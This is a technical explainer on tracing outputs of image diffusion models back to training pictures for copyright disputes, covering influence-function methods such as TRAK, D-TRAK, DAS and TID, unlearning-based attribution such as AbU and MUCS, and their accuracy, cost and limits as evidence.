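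### When a match is strong evidence of copying

The strongest matches share details that neither the prompt nor the subject explains. A yellow raincoat on a pier is weak evidence if the prompt asked for one. The evidence would be much stronger if the output and the training photo also had the same creases in the sleeve, gull half cut off by the frame and dust spot from the camera's sensor. Each detail could occur by chance, but all of them are unlikely to occur together in the same places.

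Unrequested details can reveal copying even when the rest of the picture is new. When Somepalli and colleagues added "Canvas Wall Art Print" to prompts for Stable Diffusion, about 20% of the outputs contained one particular sofa from the training data. The prompts did not ask for a sofa, so its repeated appearance is good evidence that the model had memorised it. A copied watermark is similar evidence. In *MMDT*'s tests, six open models reproduced Getty Images watermarks, which identify a collection of photographs but not a particular one.

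An examiner has to rule out a common source before concluding that the model copied the claimant's picture. In *MMDT*'s tests, every text-to-image model except DALL-E 2 reproduced a famous painting of the Declaration of Independence. Many people have photographed or scanned that painting, so an output that matches one scan may come from any of the others. For Reyes's portrait, the alternatives include the next frame from the same afternoon and reposted copies. Small differences can help distinguish these sources. If the fan site's crop has a faint logo in one corner and the output has a smudge in the same place, the model probably learned from the crop.

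The examiner also has to check the generation record for an uploaded image, which could by itself explain a near-copy. If the model produced the near-copy from text alone, and the prompt did not describe the matching details, training is by far the most likely explanation.

Such a copy is good evidence that the training data included at least one version of the portrait, and that the output depended on the included versions as a group, though perhaps not on any single one.

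Even an unmistakable likeness may have no single source if it shares no accidental details with any training image. Carlini and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama and got a recognisable picture of him that was not close to any training image. A search for copies would correctly find none. Checking whether a picture depicts a particular person requires face comparison instead.

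## Estimating influence from gradients

A similarity search doesn't account for how the model learned. Retraining the model without Ana Reyes's portrait does, but it is too expensive for most disputes over a commercial generator. An influence function is a compromise that uses the finished model to estimate what retraining would have changed. The estimate combines how strongly training on the portrait pushed the weights to change, how much the training data as a whole limit such a change, and how much a change in the weights would alter the output.

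### The formula for a model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and learns from $N$ examples. Training finds the value of $\theta$ that minimises the average loss:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(x_i,\theta)$$

At the minimum, the slope of $L$ is zero. Now make example $j$ count slightly less by subtracting $\varepsilon$ times its loss. The minimum moves to a new value, $\theta(\varepsilon)$, where the slope of the adjusted loss is zero:

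$$L'(\theta(\varepsilon))-\varepsilon\,\ell'(x_j,\theta(\varepsilon))=0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives

$$L''(\theta)\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=\ell'(x_j,\theta)$$

Each example has a share of $1/N$ in the average, so removing one completely means setting $\varepsilon$ to $1/N$. If $\theta$ moved at a constant rate all the way, the total change would be

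$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\ell'(x_j,\theta)}{L''(\theta)}$$

The top of the fraction is the example's gradient, the rate at which its loss changes as $\theta$ changes. The bottom is the curvature of the average loss. When that loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, one example cannot move $\theta$ far.

If the examples are the numbers 2, 4 and 9 and the loss is the squared distance $(\theta-x)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, 5. The gradient for the 9 is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8, and the curvature is 2. The formula predicts that removing the 9 will change $\theta$ by ⅓ × (−8 ÷ 2) = −1.33. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

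The prediction is too small because it uses the curvature of all three examples, and removing the 9 removes a third of that curvature. Dividing by the remaining share gives the exact change: −1.33 ÷ (1 − ⅓) = −2. The error shrinks as the dataset grows. If the 9 were one of 3,000 numbers with a mean of 5, removing it would change the mean by −4/2,999, and the formula would give −4/3,000.

A larger dataset does not make the formula more accurate when the examiner removes a large share of the data. If half the numbers are removed, the formula predicts only half the real change, however many numbers there were. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) usually tests such large removals, but it compares only rankings, so the formula would still get a perfect score in this simple example.

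The last step is from the weight to the output. If $m(\theta)$ measures the output, its predicted change is the slope of $m$ times the change in $\theta$. Let $m$ be the squared error on a new number, 6. At $\theta=5$ the error is 1 and the slope is −2, so the predicted change is −2 × −1.33 = 2.67. The error actually rises by 8, from 1 to 9. The prediction has the right sign but is only a third of the right size, partly because $m$ is itself a curve.

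### From one weight to millions

In a neural network, the gradient is a list with one number per weight, and the curvature is a square table, called the Hessian, with a row and a column for every weight. Division becomes multiplication by the table's inverse:

$$\Delta m\approx\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x_j)$$

Without $H^{-1}$, this would measure whether the disputed output and the training picture pull the weights in the same direction. The inverse gives less importance to directions that the training data as a whole tightly constrain. If $m$ is the model's denoising error on the disputed output, a positive result means that removing the training picture should increase the error, so the picture helped the model produce that output.

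Diffusion models complicate every part of this formula, beginning with $m$. The natural choice is the probability of generating the disputed picture, but a diffusion model does not directly provide it. It can be calculated exactly only under restrictive conditions, and the gradient of that calculation is hard to compute. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider three substitutes: the denoising error on the picture, a mathematical lower bound on its log-probability, and the probability of the whole sequence of noisy pictures that led to the picture. The last requires every intermediate picture from the generation process.

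The loss covers 1,000 noise levels. Computing a gradient at every level for every training picture is rarely practical, so researchers usually sample 10 or 100 levels.

The Hessian is far too large to store. The CIFAR-10 model that Zheng and colleagues used has 35.7 million weights, which is small by commercial standards. Its Hessian would have about 1.3 quadrillion entries and take up about 5 petabytes.

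### TRAK and its per-step version

TRAK, a method first developed for image classifiers, shortens the gradients before doing anything else. It multiplies each one by a table of random numbers, which reduces millions of entries to, say, 32,768 while roughly preserving how well any two gradients agree. The score of training picture $i$ for output $x$ is then

$$\tau_i=\phi(x)^{\top}\left(\Phi^{\top}\Phi\right)^{-1}\phi(x_i)$$

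where $\phi$ is a shortened gradient and $\Phi$ stacks the shortened gradients of all the training pictures. The product $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ replaces the Hessian, so the method never computes second derivatives.

Georgiev and colleagues adapted TRAK to diffusion models by analyzing each generation step separately. At a chosen step, they take the partly generated image, compute the model's best guess at the final image, add that step's level of noise to the guess and measure the denoising error. An examiner could therefore ask which training images influenced the steps at which a face took shape. To reduce the effects of randomness in training, the researchers averaged the scores over 100 separately saved models for CIFAR-10 and 50 for COCO, but a dispute usually involves only one model.

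They also restricted the measure to part of a picture by ignoring errors outside a hand-drawn mask. For Reyes's portrait, a mask could separate the face from the raincoat. The examples look convincing, but the researchers did not report a retraining test of the masked scores.

### D-TRAK

Zheng and colleagues tried replacing the loss in TRAK with other quantities and found that several worked better. Their preferred version, D-TRAK, uses the squared size of the model's noise prediction instead of its squared error:

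$$\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\quad\text{instead of}\quad\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

The formula no longer includes the true noise $\epsilon$, so D-TRAK does not measure how well the model predicts it. Yet on a set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of two kinds of object, the LDS for generated images rose from 0.16 to 0.26. When the researchers blended the two formulas in different proportions, the ordinary loss alone, the choice supported by theory, gave the worst result.

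### K-FAC influence functions

Mlodozeniec and colleagues kept the ordinary loss and improved the curvature estimate. They first approximated the Hessian by treating the network's output as a linear function of its weights. They then used K-FAC, which describes each layer's curvature separately with two small tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs two tables of a million numbers each instead of one table of a trillion.

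Like TRAK, K-FAC needs damping, a small constant added to the curvature table so the computer can invert it reliably. TRAK and D-TRAK could fail completely when the constant was too small, but K-FAC worked reasonably well with any sufficiently small value.

K-FAC had a higher LDS than TRAK in every setting the researchers tested, and it also beat D-TRAK in every setting when it used the denoising error as the measure. When the researchers removed the 2% or 10% of pictures that K-FAC ranked highest from CIFAR-10 and its two-class subset and retrained, the error on the generated images rose more than it did with the other methods' selections. K-FAC ranked the pictures better than the other methods, but it still didn't reliably predict the size of their effect.

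### Comparing predictions instead of losses

The loss can stay the same even when the model's behaviour changes. Suppose the true noise in a pixel is 0.5, the original model predicts 0.4, and a model retrained without the portrait predicts 0.6. Both have a squared error of 0.01, so the loss doesn't change, but the two models would remove different amounts of noise from the pixel.

In *Diffusion Attribution Score*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) therefore estimate the squared difference between the two models' predictions. They tested the idea by regenerating each of 60 generated pictures after removing 1,000 random training images. The change in the picture correlated more strongly with the change in predicted noise (0.49) than with the change in loss (0.26).

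The Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) also includes the correction that turned −1.33 into −2 in the example above. In simplified form, it is

$$\tau_i=\left\lVert\frac{g(x)^{\top}(G^{\top}G)^{-1}g(x_i)\,r_i}{1-h_i}\right\rVert^2$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the model's prediction, $G$ stacks those gradients for the training set, $r_i$ is the model's error on training picture $i$, and $h_i$ is that picture's share of the curvature, which was one third in the example. The formula squares the result, so the score is never negative, and a picture that pushed the generation away from the final image can also get a high score.

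*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to other kinds of generator, including flow-matching models. Its method, TID, is based on the score, which is the direction in which the model moves a noisy picture to make it more realistic. TID combines gradients of the model's output with K-FAC curvature to estimate how much the score would change around the disputed output if one training picture were missing.

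Gradients are much longer at some noise levels than at others, which can bias the ranking. If they are ten times as long for both the output and the training pictures, their products are a hundred times as large, and those levels almost entirely determine the ranking. TID also corrects for this by rescaling the gradients to the same length at every level. Without rescaling, its average score in a removal test on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.84 to 0.78, where 0.5 is no better than random selection. Lin and colleagues found that rescaling also improved DAS and D-TRAK.

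Using the same noise for every picture mattered even more. When Liu and colleagues gave each picture its own random noise, the score fell to 0.76, because some of the differences between gradients then came from the noise rather than the pictures.

The same study introduces TIDE, a small network trained to reproduce TID's rankings. It converts the generator's internal signals into an embedding of 768 numbers, so attribution becomes an ordinary similarity search. TIDE is fast, but it approximates TID's rankings, which are themselves estimates of what retraining would do. An examiner would also have to train a new version for each generator and training set.

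### Accuracy and cost

The LDS figures in the table come from Lin and colleagues, who used generated pictures and 100 noise levels for the gradient methods. The removal figures come from Liu and colleagues, who used Serrà and colleagues' removal test. Figures are comparable only within a column.

| Method | LDS, CIFAR-10 | LDS, ArtBench-5 | Removal, CIFAR-10 | Removal, ArtBench-10 | Removal, COCO | Work for each new output |
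|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 | One embedding |
| Per-step TRAK | 0.07 | 0.13 | – | – | – | Gradients of the output |
| TRAK | 0.10 | 0.20 | – | – | – | Gradients of the output |
| D-TRAK | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 | Gradients of the output |
| DAS | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 | Gradients of the output |
| TID | – | – | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 | A pass through the training set |
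| TIDE | – | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Milliseconds |

The LDS comparison is slightly unfair to per-step TRAK, which is designed for intermediate pictures rather than finished ones. K-FAC influence functions are missing because they were tested under different conditions. TIDE's apparent lead over TID on CIFAR-10 is within the margin of error.

On CIFAR-10, DAS did better on real pictures held back from training (LDS 0.33) than on generated ones (LDS 0.24). An expert should quote the lower figure, because the disputed picture is generated.

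The last column leaves out the work of preparing the training side, which takes the most computation in TRAK, D-TRAK and DAS. How this work compares with training depends on how many times the model was trained on each picture. Zheng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model on each picture 200 times, so computing gradients at 10 noise levels requires only about 5% as many calculations as the training did. But Microsoft's Lens was trained on each picture only about one and a half times in its first main training stage. Computing gradients at 10 levels for its 800 million pictures would take 8 billion calculations, more than six times as many as that stage. The same amount of computation might be enough to retrain the model without the portrait.

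An examiner can reuse gradients for other outputs, but storing them for Lens's training set would take about 105 terabytes at 32,768 numbers per picture. TID avoids this storage but needs a new pass through the training set for every disputed picture.

Lin and colleagues suggest using CLIP to pick the 1,000 training pictures most similar to the output and scoring only those. This makes a large search practical, but it gives a score of zero to any picture that influenced the output without resembling it.

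### How close the tests come to Stable Diffusion

None of these studies traced an output of the full Stable Diffusion model to its LAION training images. Zheng and colleagues and Lin and colleagues came closest, by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on 5,000 or 12,500 paintings from the ArtBench collection. They trained a LoRA add-on of 25.5 million weights, computed gradients for those weights only, and scored only the fine-tuning paintings. Georgiev and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2 to study when features appear, but did not attribute those features to training images.

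The other models were smaller and trained from scratch. The largest Zheng and colleagues used had 118.8 million weights and was trained on 5,000 celebrity faces. Liu and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single high-end chip.

In the fine-tuning test with 5,000 paintings, Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 that D-TRAK or TRAK ranked highest for each of 60 outputs, then retrained the add-on. The median CLIP similarity between the old and new pictures was 0.77 after D-TRAK's removals and 0.84 after TRAK's, so D-TRAK had found the more influential paintings. Gradient methods are most useful for fine-tuning sets of this size, where retraining without each picture in turn would take too long.

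### Sensitivity analysis

Scarvelis and Solomon (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models*, avoid both the weights and the Hessian. An ideal diffusion model's score depends only on its training data, so they differentiate it with respect to the data directly. If a small share of the training set changes to a new group of pictures, the score at a noisy picture $z$ starts to change at the rate

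$$\frac{\nu_t(z)}{\rho_t(z)}\left(s^{\nu}_t(z)-s^{\rho}_t(z)\right)$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the direction a model trained only on the new group would take, $s^{\nu}_t$, and the current direction, $s^{\rho}_t$. The fraction is the likelihood of the half-finished picture $z$ as a noisy version of the new group, divided by its likelihood under the current model, so the effect is largest when $z$ could easily have come from the new group. Adding up the effects over the course of generation predicts how the final pixels will change.

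An examiner needs the suspect pictures and access to the model's scores, but not its weights or training set. A public image service doesn't offer this access, though a court could order it. The calculation takes roughly as much compute as generating a picture and working out its probability along the way.

Scarvelis and Solomon tested the method by adding photographs that matched the description "a photo of an old man" to a set of celebrity faces, with the added photographs making up 10% of the training data. The median correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the generated pictures was 0.46, or 0.66 when they fine-tuned the model on the new photographs instead. On handwritten digits, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.51.

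These correlations are moderate and apply to large groups of pictures, not to a single portrait. The formula also produces a result whether or not the company trained on the suspect pictures, so it cannot replace evidence that they were in the training set.

### Response trajectories

A single score for a whole picture may not show which of the picture's features the score reflects. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* demonstrates this with a model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, which then had to generate red triangles. The researchers wanted one list of training pictures that matched the colour and another that matched the shape. The pictures in D-TRAK's top ten were almost always red, but only 1% of them were triangles.

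The paper's own method, CADT, runs the model twice on the same noisy picture, changing only the relevant part of the description, such as "red" to "blue". It records how the network's internal signals differ between the two runs during denoising, then searches for training pictures with a similar pattern. About 92% of its top ten matches had the right shape and 94% had the right colour.

The main tests of CADT count how many of the retrieved pictures share a feature with the output. They do not test whether removing those pictures from the training data would change the output, so a high CADT score is better evidence that the pictures resemble the output than that the output depends on them.

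### The fragility objection

The derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of the loss. Neural networks generally have no such point, so retraining might settle on quite different weights. Developers also often stop training early to prevent memorisation, which leaves the slope nonzero. Scarvelis and Solomon cite a 2020 paper by Basu, Pope and Feizi, which found that the accuracy of influence functions for deep networks depends heavily on the network's settings.

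Experiments on diffusion models give this objection some support. TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.02 with 10 noise levels and 0.10 with 100. Its accuracy also depended on which saved version of the model the researchers used, and the final version was not the best. The amount of damping matters too. To find the best settings, an examiner would have to retrain the model many times, which the method is meant to avoid.

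Defenders can answer that newer methods are less sensitive. D-TRAK works best on the final version of the model, which an examiner is most likely to have, and K-FAC works with a wide range of damping values. They can also point out that models with different weights can produce similar pictures, since separately trained small models often make nearly the same image from the same noise. But this second point may also count against them, because an image that barely depends on the training run may barely depend on any one training picture.

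An expert can partly answer the objection with tests. They should choose the settings on a similar but smaller model that they can retrain, and fix them before scoring the disputed output. Then they should repeat the calculation with different noise draws, damping values and numbers of noise levels. If Reyes's portrait ranks third in one run and three-thousandth in another, its rank is not evidence that it influenced the output. A stable rank is necessary but not sufficient, because a method can be consistently wrong.

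### When the less justified formula scores better

Zheng and colleagues' D-TRAK gets better test results than TRAK, but they call its design theoretically unjustified. An expert who uses TRAK can explain that its score is meant to estimate how much the model's error would change if training data were removed. If the expert used D-TRAK instead, an opposing lawyer could fairly ask why the size of a noise prediction should reveal anything about a photograph's influence.

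Lin and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why D-TRAK works better. They argue that attribution should measure how the model's predictions change, and that including the true noise interferes with this measurement. D-TRAK leaves the true noise out, but it still reduces the model's predictions for a whole image to one number. On their account, this makes D-TRAK a rough version of DAS.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues' results suggest instead that the ordinary loss works well if the curvature estimate is good enough. Liu and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on this. They kept TID's K-FAC curvature and changed only the quantity whose gradient it used. The removal score was 0.84 for the model's output, 0.81 for D-TRAK's squared size and 0.76 for the loss. They also found that a simpler curvature estimate scored higher than the one Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer (0.84 against 0.79), whereas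 Mlodozeniec and colleagues had found their preferred estimate slightly better. The two groups used different models and tests, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

Better theory has not reliably produced better rankings elsewhere either. When Liu and colleagues restored the correction terms from the exact derivation, including the one that fixed the example with 2, 4 and 9, the score changed by less than 1%. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the gradient of the ordinary loss predicted changes in their lower bound on log-probability better than the gradient of the bound itself did.

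The defenders' best reply is that retraining tests, rather than derivations, show whether a method works, just as doctors use some drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. But a drug trial supports using the drug on patients like those tested, and the retraining tests used small models and large groups of pictures. Without a sound theory, an expert has little basis for extending the results to larger models or to single pictures.

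The expert should therefore present the score as a ranking, report how accurate that ranking was in tests and on which models, and not treat the score as a measure of how much a training picture contributed. Liu and colleagues warn that attribution scores "alone do not establish copying or entitlement to compensation".

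## Attributing an output by unlearning it

Gradient methods start from each training picture and estimate how removing it would change the output. Unlearning takes less compute because it starts from the output. The examiner makes the model forget the disputed image, then checks which training pictures the model has become worse at denoising. If forgetting the image of the woman on the pier also makes the model worse at denoising Ana Reyes's portrait, the examiner infers that the portrait helped produce that image.

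### Reversing the question

Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, compare two quantities. In the form used for unlearning, they are

$$\text{forward}=\mathcal{L}(\hat z;\theta_{D\setminus i})-\mathcal{L}(\hat z;\theta_D)\qquad\text{reverse}=\mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta_{-\hat z})-\mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta_D)$$

Here $\hat z$ is the output with its prompt, $z_i$ is a training picture with its caption, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the denoising loss. The original weights are $\theta_D$, the weights after retraining without picture $i$ are $\theta_{D\setminus i}$, and the weights after unlearning the output are $\theta_{-\hat z}$. A dispute is about the forward quantity, which is how much removing picture $i$ changes the loss on the output, but unlearning measures the reverse, which is how much removing the output changes the loss on picture $i$.

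Computing the forward quantity requires a different altered model for every training picture, while the reverse quantity requires only one, which the examiner runs on each training picture without computing any gradients. On one image classifier, Ko and colleagues found that computing gradients took up to 11 times as long as running the model.

The shortcut assumes that if the portrait influences the output more than another picture does, then the output also influences the portrait more than the other picture. The influence formula $\nabla m^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell$ is exactly symmetric in this way because the Hessian $H$ is a symmetric matrix, so swapping the output and the training picture gives the same number. But the formula only approximates retraining, and the effects of real retraining need not be symmetric.

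### How the model forgets one picture

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) built a method on this idea in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*. The method, now known as Attribution by Unlearning (AbU), has four steps.

1. **Raise the loss on the output.** Unlearning shifts the weights in the opposite direction to training. Done carelessly, this also destroys the model's ability to draw everything else.
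2. **Protect the rest.** AbU therefore looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$-\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta)+\frac{N}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}F(\theta-\theta_0)$$

   The first term rewards forgetting the output. The second penalises any move away from the original weights $\theta_0$, and the penalty is heaviest for weights on which the $N$ training pictures depend most. $F$, the Fisher information, measures that dependence. AbU keeps one number per weight, the average squared gradient over the training set. The resulting update is

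$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta)$$

   where $\alpha$ sets the step size. If two weights have the same gradient, but $F$ is 4 for one and 0.5 for the other, the second moves eight times as far.
3. **Change only a few weights.** AbU updates the "key" and "value" weights in the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of the prompt to parts of the picture. The rest of the network stays fixed.
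4. **Score the training pictures.** The score is the rise in each picture's loss, averaged over a sample of noise levels. Unrelated pictures should score close to zero.

When Wang and colleagues removed the safeguard, the method chose training pictures no better than random selection. It still worked when they kept the safeguard and updated all the weights, but less well.

AbU can also unlearn only part of an output. The researchers drew separate boxes around a motorcycle and a stop sign in one generated picture, and each box led to different training pictures. An examiner could draw a box around Reyes's face to keep the raincoat from dominating the result, but the researchers did not check these partial scores by retraining.

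### The retraining test

Wang and colleagues tested AbU and competing methods on 110 images generated by a model trained on the 118,287 photographs in COCO. For each image and each method, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training photographs that the method ranked highest and trained a new model from scratch.

Removing the 500 pictures that AbU ranked highest, 0.4% of the training set, raised the loss on the output as much as removing about 57,500 random pictures. Removing the top 500 from the gradient method D-TRAK was equivalent to removing 55,800 random pictures, and the figure for a similarity search with DINO embeddings was 44,300. AbU's lead over D-TRAK is within the margin of error.

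Comparing the regenerated pictures gives a different result. Removing 4,000 training pictures produced an average squared pixel difference from the original output of 0.078 for D-TRAK, 0.061 for AbU and 0.040 for random removals. AbU ranks training pictures by their loss, so a test based on loss may suit it better than one based on the pictures a court can see.

In a check on 40 outputs, removing the 4,000 training pictures that AbU ranked highest reduced the CLIP similarity between the old and new versions of the output to 0.61. For pictures generated from similar captions, the similarity was 0.83. The removed pictures, at least as a group, therefore mattered more to the disputed output than to others like it.

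The researchers also used part of the 2023 benchmark of fine-tuned models, in which a method must find the fine-tuning pictures among 100,000 random ones from LAION. On 10 models fine-tuned on objects, AbU did about as well as embeddings trained for the benchmark. On 10 models fine-tuned on artists' styles, it did clearly better than those embeddings, and better than D-TRAK.

The prompts here made AbU's task easier because they included a special word that fine-tuning had tied to the target pictures. Without that word, AbU was less accurate but still did well. It also needed 100 unlearning steps on these models, compared with one on the COCO model, so an expert cannot assume that settings from one model will suit another.

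### A fast embedding that imitates the slow scores

Unlearning an output is quick, but measuring the loss on every training picture takes much longer. For Stable Diffusion, scoring 100,000 candidates for a single output took 15 hours on one chip. At that rate, scoring the 400 million pictures in LAION-400M would take nearly seven years.

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, avoid this by training an embedding to predict the slow method's rankings. They first improved the slow method by replacing AbU's one-number-per-weight safeguard with a version of K-FAC, which also takes account of how weights interact. They call the result AbU+. The rest of the procedure for COCO was:

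1. They generated 5,000 pictures and found the 10,000 training pictures most similar to each.
2. AbU+ ranked those candidates, producing 50 million examples of a rank.
3. A small network learned to turn a picture's DINO embedding and its caption's CLIP embedding into a new embedding. Training pushed the similarity between an output and a training picture to match the rank that AbU+ had given.
4. They computed the new embedding for every training picture. A new output then needs only an ordinary similarity search.

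The table shows the results on the 110 COCO outputs. A larger rise in loss or a lower similarity means the method found more influential pictures.

| Method | Time per output | Rise in loss (thousandths), 500 removed | Rise in loss (thousandths), 4,000 removed | CLIP similarity, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.79 |
| DINO and caption embeddings, before training | 0.02 seconds | 4.9 | 8.0 | 0.63 |
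| Fast embedding | 0.02 seconds | 5.3 | 9.4 | 0.61 |
| D-TRAK | 47 seconds | 5.4 | 9.6 | 0.64 |
| AbU | 2.3 hours | 5.6 | 9.8 | 0.64 |
| AbU+ | 2.3 hours | 5.8 | 10.7 | 0.58 |

The fast embedding is about 400,000 times faster than AbU+ and keeps much of its advantage over a plain similarity search. It is also about 2,500 times faster than D-TRAK, with similar results.

Wang and colleagues then applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and LAION-400M, where a search takes a few seconds. They tested its accuracy here only by comparing the fast embedding's ranking of 100,000 candidates for each test output with AbU+'s ranking. Training improved the agreement between the two, which was still improving when they ran out of examples.

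Nobody retrained Stable Diffusion to check either ranking, and the researchers write that they "cannot definitively verify that these attributions reflect true influence". The evidence is indirect. AbU+ passed a retraining test, but on a model with a training set more than 3,000 times smaller than Stable Diffusion's. The fast method imitates AbU+, so it will learn any mistakes AbU+ makes on Stable Diffusion.

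Attribution by unlearning may rank the wrong training images highly. On Stable Diffusion, AbU+'s rankings followed the words of the prompt more than the look of the picture. When one prompt mentioned magical owls, the top-ranked training pictures were scenes of owls, even though the generated picture contained none. This may be partly because AbU+ changes only the weights that process the prompt. A photograph captioned "woman in yellow raincoat on a pier" might score highly for an output with that prompt even if the model had taken the woman's appearance from elsewhere.

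The fast embedding also predicts only the ranking of the pictures. If Reyes's portrait ranks first, the result doesn't show whether it was far ahead of the others or almost level with a thousand of them.

### Mirrored unlearning

Serrà and colleagues write that current attribution methods "lack reliability and robustness", and that this keeps them out of real-world use. Their method, MUCS, keeps the reversal but changes both the unlearning and the scoring. They use "mirrored" to mean that the output and the training pictures swap roles.

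MUCS unlearns the output with two opposed updates at once, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{training pictures})-0.2\,\mathcal{L}(\text{output})$$

The second term pushes the model to forget the output, which also damages its handling of other pictures. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on random training pictures, which repairs that damage. Ideally, the only damage left is specific to the output and the training pictures most closely tied to it.

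MUCS also limits how far the forgetting goes by estimating the loss of an untrained network and stopping once the loss on the output reaches 95% of that level. Outputs that are harder to forget therefore get more steps, whereas AbU uses a fixed number.

To score a training picture, MUCS compares its loss before unlearning, $L_1$, with its loss afterwards, $L_2$:

$$\text{skew}=\frac{L_2-L_1}{L_2+L_1}$$

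The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a skew of 0.33, but a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives only 0.09. Pictures that are always hard to denoise therefore don't rank highest just because their losses fluctuate more.

The program averages the skew over 100 draws of noise, and uses the same 100 for both models and every training picture. Otherwise a picture might score highly because it happened to get difficult noise the second time. Reusing the same noise mattered more than any other part of the design. Without it, the average score on COCO fell by 19%.

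MUCS leaves out the last 30% of the generation steps when it picks noise levels, to focus on layout and colour. This improved the results slightly but may be the wrong emphasis in a dispute over a face.

The table gives the results of Serrà and colleagues' removal test, in which 0.5 is no better than random selection.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues' unlearning method | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
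| AbU | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAS (gradients) | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| MUCS | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

MUCS was also faster than the gradient methods and AbU, taking 57 minutes per output on COCO. Its lead on COCO was small, and a plain DINO search beat it when the researchers measured changes in the picture by CLIP similarity alone. In a later test of the same kind, Liu and colleagues' gradient method TID did worse than MUCS on CIFAR-10 but better on the other two datasets, so unlearning has no clear advantage over the best gradient methods.

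AbU's results are hard to reconcile with its success in 2024. Serrà and colleagues chose its settings on CIFAR-10 using a model that takes no text, so they could not change only the weights that process the prompt, as AbU usually does. AbU's selections for different outputs also shared many training pictures, so it removed fewer in total than random selection did, which may have lowered its score a little.

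Serrà and colleagues suggest that the earlier unlearning methods are poorly formulated and have settings that are hard to choose. Both studies could be right about the models they tested, in which case an expert who relies on AbU would have to show that it works on a model very similar to the disputed one, because a good result on a less similar model is weak evidence.

The same caution applies to MUCS. Its developers warn that it may become less reliable with larger training sets or highly redundant data, and commercial training sets are both large and highly redundant. They tested it on images no more than 64 pixels wide.

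### Is influence the same in both directions?

The one-weight model that learned the mean of 2, 4 and 9 shows where the symmetry fails. The number 6 again stands for the output. Removing a training number and retraining gives the forward effect. For the reverse effect, the model unlearns the 6 by minimising the sum of the squared errors on 2, 4 and 9 minus the squared error on 6. This moves the best weight from 5 to 4.5.

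| Training number | Influence formula, either direction | Forward: change in error on the 6 | Reverse: change in error on the training number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.00 | −0.75 | −2.75 |
| 4 | −0.67 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 9 | +2.67 | +8.00 | +4.25 |

The formula gives the same answer in both directions, but the actual effects differ. Both directions correctly identify the 9 as the number that helped most. Removing either of the other two numbers has exactly the same effect on the 6, but the reverse direction shows a large difference between them. The symmetry holds for very small changes to the weights, and AbU and MUCS deliberately make larger ones.

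Ko and colleagues measured both directions in real classifiers. In a simple model with almost no randomness in its training, they removed or added one picture at a time, and the correlations between the two effects ranged from 0.97 to almost 1. The rank correlations, which matter more for attribution, were lower, at 0.73 to 0.90.

With neural networks, random variation between training runs hid the effect of a single picture, so the researchers compared 30 groups of training pictures, deliberately mislabeling between 0% and 100% of each group. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.86 with 1,000 test pictures and 0.69 with 50. A dispute usually concerns one output and perhaps one portrait, and the differences between photographs of piers are much subtler than those between right and wrong labels.

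Ko and colleagues also tried their method on Stable Diffusion models fine-tuned on a picture of an object, and report that it picked out that picture from as many as 20,000 candidates. This shows that the reverse direction can find a picture that fine-tuning has strongly emphasised, but it doesn't test whether the two directions agree for ordinary training pictures. The retraining tests of AbU and MUCS provide better evidence on diffusion models, though only for groups of hundreds or thousands of pictures.

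### How an opposing expert could test the result

The most damaging test may be to score pictures that the model never trained on, whose true influence is zero. Unlearning a generated image of a woman on a pier will probably make the model worse at many pictures of women on piers, whether it trained on them or not. If the photographer has an unpublished frame from the same afternoon, and it scores as highly as the published portrait, then the portrait's score is not evidence that the model used it. This test takes only a few extra runs of the model that the first expert has already altered.

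Unlearning an output and removing a training image can also give different results when the training set contains copies. Unlearning the output may raise the loss on the portrait and on every crop of it, even if removing any one of these images would leave the output unchanged.

An opposing expert could also vary the calculation in ways that should not matter:

- Give the portrait a different but accurate caption. If its rank collapses, the score depended largely on the words.
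- Unlearn several unrelated outputs, such as pictures of teapots. If the portrait ranks highly for those too, its rank for the disputed output means little.
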